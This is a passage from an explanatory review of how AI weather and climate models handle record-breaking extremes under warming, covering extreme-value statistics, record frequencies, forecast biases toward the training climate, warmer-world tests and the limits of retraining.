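Zhang and colleagues' last suggestion is to borrow from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events beyond the data. Its central result is that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow nearly the same type of curve:

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A negative ξ means there is a highest possible value. Statisticians estimate both numbers from moderately extreme days and use them to calculate the probability of a record.

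The answer is very sensitive to ξ. For example, if the threshold is 35 °C, σ is 1.5 °C and ξ is −0.2, a day above 35 °C has a 0.4 per cent chance of exceeding 40 °C, and the maximum possible is 42.5 °C. If ξ is −0.1 instead, the chance is 1.7 per cent and the maximum is 50 °C. A few decades of data are often not enough to tell the two values of ξ apart.

Lancelin and colleagues had this problem when they fitted the curve to sets of 400 PlaSim runs. The range of the estimates included the correct values, but for heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years, it was up to four times as wide as with AI-guided sampling.

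A weather forecast needs the chance of a record given today's atmosphere. The theory might help, for example, with the statistically corrected IFS ensemble, which forecast too many heat records. Wessel and colleagues suspect that its bell curve gives too much probability to extreme heat. A tail with a negative ξ would fall off faster, which could make the probabilities more reliable but would not add any information about which days will bring a record.

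## How warming moves weather beyond the training data

The fifth premise of the Geneva–KIT explanation is that a warming climate keeps producing records. This is true of heat records, but cold records become rarer. Warming gradually shifts ordinary temperatures, and developers can follow that shift by retraining models on newer data. It also makes events that far exceed anything on record more likely, and no archive of past weather contains such an event before it happens.

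### How often records should fall

In an unchanging climate where each year is independent of the others, the chance that a new year beats all n previous years is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of temperatures. After the 39 years from 1979 to 2017, that chance is 2.5 per cent. A place would set about 5.2 records in its first 100 years of measurements, counting the first year as a record, and only about 7.5 in its first 1,000.

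Warming gives later years an advantage. Suppose each year's highest July temperature follows a Gumbel distribution, a common curve for yearly maxima, with a scale of β. If the curve moves up by ν each year without changing shape, the chance that year n sets a heat record is

e^(nν/β) / (e^(ν/β) + e^(2ν/β) + … + e^(nν/β)).

Without warming, every term equals 1 and the chance is 1/n. With warming of 0.03 °C a year and a scale of 1 °C, the chance in year 40 is 4.2 per cent. If the lowest July temperature varies as much and warms as fast, the chance of a cold record that year is 1.3 per cent. After about 1.2 °C of warming, a heat record is therefore about three times as likely as a cold one.

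How much warming raises the chance of a record depends on the size of the trend compared with the natural variation from year to year. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximation for temperatures that follow a bell curve: the chance of a record in the nth year of measurements is 1/n plus a term proportional to the trend divided by the standard deviation. Heat records have therefore increased more in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, than at high latitudes.

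### How often they fall now

Fischer, the review's lead author, is also a co-author of the Geneva–KIT study. The review compares the observed frequency of all-time records on land with the frequency expected in an unchanging climate:

| Type of record | Period | Observed frequency divided by expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Daily heat | 2016–2024 | about 4.1 |
| Daily heat | 2024 alone | 6.2 |
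| Daily cold, in ERA5 | 2016–2024 | about 0.5 |
| Daily cold, in BEST, a dataset of gridded observations | 2014–2022 | about 0.2 |
| One-day rainfall, in ERA5 | 2016–2024 | about 1.45 |

Since 2010, 62 per cent of the land surface has had an all-time heat record and 8 per cent an all-time cold record. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather*, heat records became rarer after 1950, but more slowly than they would have in an unchanging climate. Over the past 15 years they have become more common again.

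The Geneva–KIT study also found more heat records than cold ones in 2020, at a ratio of about five to one. But its counts are not yearly record rates, because one hot spell counts again at every scored time and in every neighbouring cell. Across 244,450 cells and 12 months, the study counted 5.5 heat records and 1.1 cold records per 100 cell-months. The share of cell-months with at least one record must be lower, because some had several. The counts also cannot be compared directly with the theoretical 2.5 per cent, because the old records and the main test use different times of day.

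The ratio of heat to cold records depends on the reference data. When the researchers identified records from HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5, they found only 1.6 heat records for every cold one.

The premise that warming moves weather beyond the training data is therefore well supported for heat. Warming makes cold records rarer, so if AI models miss them, the problem should come up less often over time.

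### Records broken by a wide margin

Forecast errors do more harm when a record is broken by a large margin, and warming makes large margins much more likely. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021), an earlier study led by Fischer, used climate models to study week-long heat extremes that break the old record by at least three standard deviations. Such events would be nearly impossible without warming. With high emissions, they are two to seven times as likely in 2021–2050 as in the previous three decades, and three to 21 times as likely in 2051–2080. In that later period, one would occur somewhere in the northern middle latitudes about every 6 to 37 years.

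The chance of such an event depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how warm it already is. If temperatures stopped rising, the archive would come to cover the warmer climate, and records broken by wide margins would become rare again. The frequency of heat records in general also depends on the rate of warming. Fischer and colleagues project that by the end of the century, daily heat records on land will be 19.7 times as frequent as in an unchanging climate if emissions are very high, but only 1.8 times as frequent, which is below today's level, if emissions are very low. How often AI models have to forecast unprecedented heat will therefore depend partly on future emissions.

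### Forecasts that resemble an older climate

If a network learns the climate of its training years, its forecasts for later years should be too cold. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked for this in forecasts of land temperature for the five northern winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. They used Pangu-Weather and a later version of FourCastNet, whose training years centre on about 1998 and 1997:

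| Average error against ERA5 | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days ahead | −0.35 °C | −0.26 °C |
| 9 days ahead | −0.45 °C | −0.07 °C |
| 9 days ahead, hottest 10% | −0.91 °C | −0.34 °C |
| 9 days ahead, coldest 10% | about 0 °C | +0.12 °C |

On average, the forecasts most closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. Landsberg and Barnes attribute the larger error in the hottest tenth to a lack of examples. Temperatures at least as cold as today's coldest tenth appear in the training data two to three times as often as temperatures at least as hot as today's hottest tenth.

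But a model with no special difficulty with heat could produce the same figures. Relative to its average error of −0.45 °C, FourCastNet is about 0.45 °C too cold at the hot end and 0.45 °C too warm at the cold end. A uniform cold bias would produce this symmetry if the forecasts also varied too little, as nine-day forecasts tend to do when networks are trained to minimize average error. The starting data may also contribute to the bias, because both models started from American analyses while the researchers scored them against ERA5.

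A cold bias does not always come from a changing climate. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), a study of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in American heatwaves, found that both models forecast temperatures that were too low during a heatwave in the south-eastern United States in May 2004, which falls within their training years. In a comparison of summer heatwaves, the cold bias was similar in training and test years. To show that the climate has moved beyond a model's training data, researchers need to find a bias that grows after the training period ends, not just a bias in recent years.

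Landsberg and Barnes also tested a version of ACE2 that was trained on ERA5 and receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its simulation of 1996–2010, years its developers had left out of training, was 0.35 °C too cold over land in winter. A pull towards the average of the training data, whose middle year was about 1975, fits this bias better than a failure to go beyond the warmest training years. It cannot simply be the latter, because the training data included most of 2011–2022, which was warmer than the simulated period. The bias was also largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

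### Forecasts that start in a warmer world

The Geneva–KIT study chose its events by their outcome, so it could not show how AI models handle unfamiliar starting conditions. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by running ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The 2049 conditions came from a detailed physics-based climate simulation and were about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

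All three models remained skilful, with temperature errors about as large in 2049 as in 2023. This is substantial evidence against the idea that networks break down as soon as their inputs leave the training climate, although the researchers scored global averages and did not examine record-breaking extremes. The 2049 test may also have been somewhat easy, because the simulation used a version of the European Centre's physical model, and AIFS and GraphCast had both received further training on data from that centre. In the first two days of the forecasts, AIFS had smaller errors for 2049 than for 2023.

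The forecasts did drift towards the climate the models knew:

| Change in global average temperature | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in 1955 | +0.3 °C over 10 days | +0.3 °C over 10 days | −0.03 °C a day |
| Starting in 2023 | little change | little change | −0.03 °C a day |
| Starting in 2049 | −0.04 °C a day | little change | −0.07 °C a day |

GraphCast's average temperature for 2049 stayed stable because its forecasts cooled over land and warmed over the tropical oceans, and the two errors cancelled out. Pangu-Weather's forecasts cooled in every climate, so only the extra cooling in 2049 can come from the warmer conditions. Over land, all three models' forecasts cooled most where 2049 was much warmer than 2023.

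Some of this drift probably comes from missing information. The models receive no data on sea ice, for example, and all three models' forecasts cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where much of the ice had gone by 2049 in the simulation. Without sea ice data, a network will forecast the temperatures that usually occur with ice even after it has melted. Rackow and colleagues suggest adding sea ice, ocean and soil data to the inputs.

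The drift is also far too small to explain the errors on records. At AIFS's rate, a two-day forecast would drift cooler by less than 0.1 °C, and Landsberg and Barnes found average biases of about 0.3 °C. In the Geneva–KIT study, the AI models' two-day forecasts were up to about 5 °C too cool for the heat records broken by the widest margins. Drift over land can exceed the global average, but a general lag behind the climate would still explain only a small part of that error.

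### One storm in three climates

In February 2017, an atmospheric river brought heavy rain to northern California and contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) examines how the same storm would have developed in a pre-industrial climate and in a much warmer one at the end of this century. The study changed the temperatures in the starting state to match each climate, then ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet, with a physics-based model as the reference.

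In the physics-based model, present-day warming added 5 to 6 per cent to the water vapour over the dam. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the original FourCastNet gave increases of similar size, while the newer FourCastNet showed almost none. For the late-century climate, the physics-based model added about 4 kilograms of vapour per square metre at the storm's first peak and 6 at the second. The AI models all added less. They mostly got the direction of the change right but underestimated its size, especially for the late-century climate.

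When the researchers changed only the temperatures, both versions of FourCastNet lost almost all of the added warmth within a day. Warm air takes up more space, so the heights at which the air reaches a given pressure should rise too. When the researchers also adjusted those heights, both versions kept much more of the warming, and the newer one reproduced its pattern well. The added warmth was as far from the training climate as before, so much of the original failure must have come from the mismatch between temperatures and heights in the starting state. However, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did worse with the adjustment.

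The experiment covers one storm, and there are no observations to check the physics-based model against for 2090. It is still one of the closest tests so far of whether AI forecasts level off as conditions become warmer. A soft cap would produce a weak response to strong warming, but so would a drift towards the training climate.

### Oceans warmer than any in the archive

Simulating climate is harder than forecasting weather, because errors that hardly matter over ten days can build up over decades. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere, some of which also use physical equations. Nearly all were trained on ERA5 data from within 1979–2014. The models then simulated 1979–2024 using observed sea temperatures, without information on carbon dioxide. NeuralGCM, ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM reproduced the strong warming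 of 2015–2024 fairly well, though DLESyM's training data included the first year and a half of that period. Three others underestimated the warming.

The researchers also raised all sea temperatures by 2 °C and 4 °C. Physics-based models respond by warming the land slightly more than the ocean. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came close to this. The two ArchesWeather models warmed land and sea about equally, and three models implausibly cooled the land.

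NeuralGCM solves physical equations, but DLESyM is purely a neural network, so a plausible response did not require physical equations. The models were trained on the same archive but did not all show the same failure. They also differed in how they filled in sea temperatures over land, where none exist, but Henn and colleagues doubt that this explains all the differences in their responses.

The RealClimate post *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) suggests that the models learn correlations and make predictions as if these will continue. In the historical record, the atmosphere seldom has to respond to a sudden change in ocean temperature, so a network can do well by predicting that conditions will stay much the same. The post reports early results suggesting that training on simulations with abrupt, almost random changes in ocean temperature might make networks respond more realistically.

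Beucler and colleagues liken record-breaking weather to climates outside the historical record, but the parallel has limits. *Beyond the record* reports that ArchesWeatherGen forecast many local records well in 2022. Its climate version, however, missed the extra warming over land when the oceans were 4 °C warmer. A model can therefore be useful for forecasting records in the next few years and still be unreliable in a much warmer climate.

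### What retraining can and cannot follow

The most direct response to a changing climate is to retrain the model on newer data. Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested them on 2021. The version trained through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, but newer data improved the forecasts of pressure patterns about 5 km above the ground. The improvement may come from training on more recent weather or from training on more data. Training a version with a recent year in place of an old one would separate these two effects.

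*UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), which describes a set of GraphCast forecasts for 1979–2024, also reports that versions trained on data through 2020 do better in recent years than those trained only through 2017. It warns users that a model can become stale. The decline must be slow, however, because the error of two-day forecasts of the same pressure patterns showed no significant trend between 1980 and 2023.

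Neither test measured how well retraining helps with records. The earlier July example at least shows how it changes the number of unprecedented values that a model faces. The table gives the chance of a heat record at one place in a given year, with warming of 0.03 °C a year:

| Year | Any record, archive ends in 2017 | Any record, archive updated yearly | Broken by 3 °C or more, archive ends in 2017 | Broken by 3 °C or more, archive updated yearly |
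|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 2027 | 5.5% | 3.8% | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| 2047 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

The 3 °C figures are probably too high, because a Gumbel distribution has no upper limit and real temperatures usually have one. The comparison is still informative. Without updates, the chance of unprecedented heat more than doubles in three decades. With yearly updates, it falls towards about 3 per cent, whereas in an unchanging climate it would keep falling towards zero.

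Updating also only partly offsets the pull towards an older climate, because each added year moves the average training year forward by only half a year. A model trained on 1979–2017 and used in 2018 is 20 years ahead of its average training year, while one trained on 1979–2046 and used in 2047 would be more than 34 years ahead. Developers could give recent years more weight or finish the training on them, as they did with AIFS and the operational GraphCast. Dropping the old years altogether would remove some of the rare extremes that a network most needs.

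However often a model is retrained, its training data cannot include an event that has not happened yet. A model retrained in 2022 could learn from the June 2021 heatwave in western North America, but a model in use that June had to forecast it from weaker heatwaves in the same region or comparable ones elsewhere.
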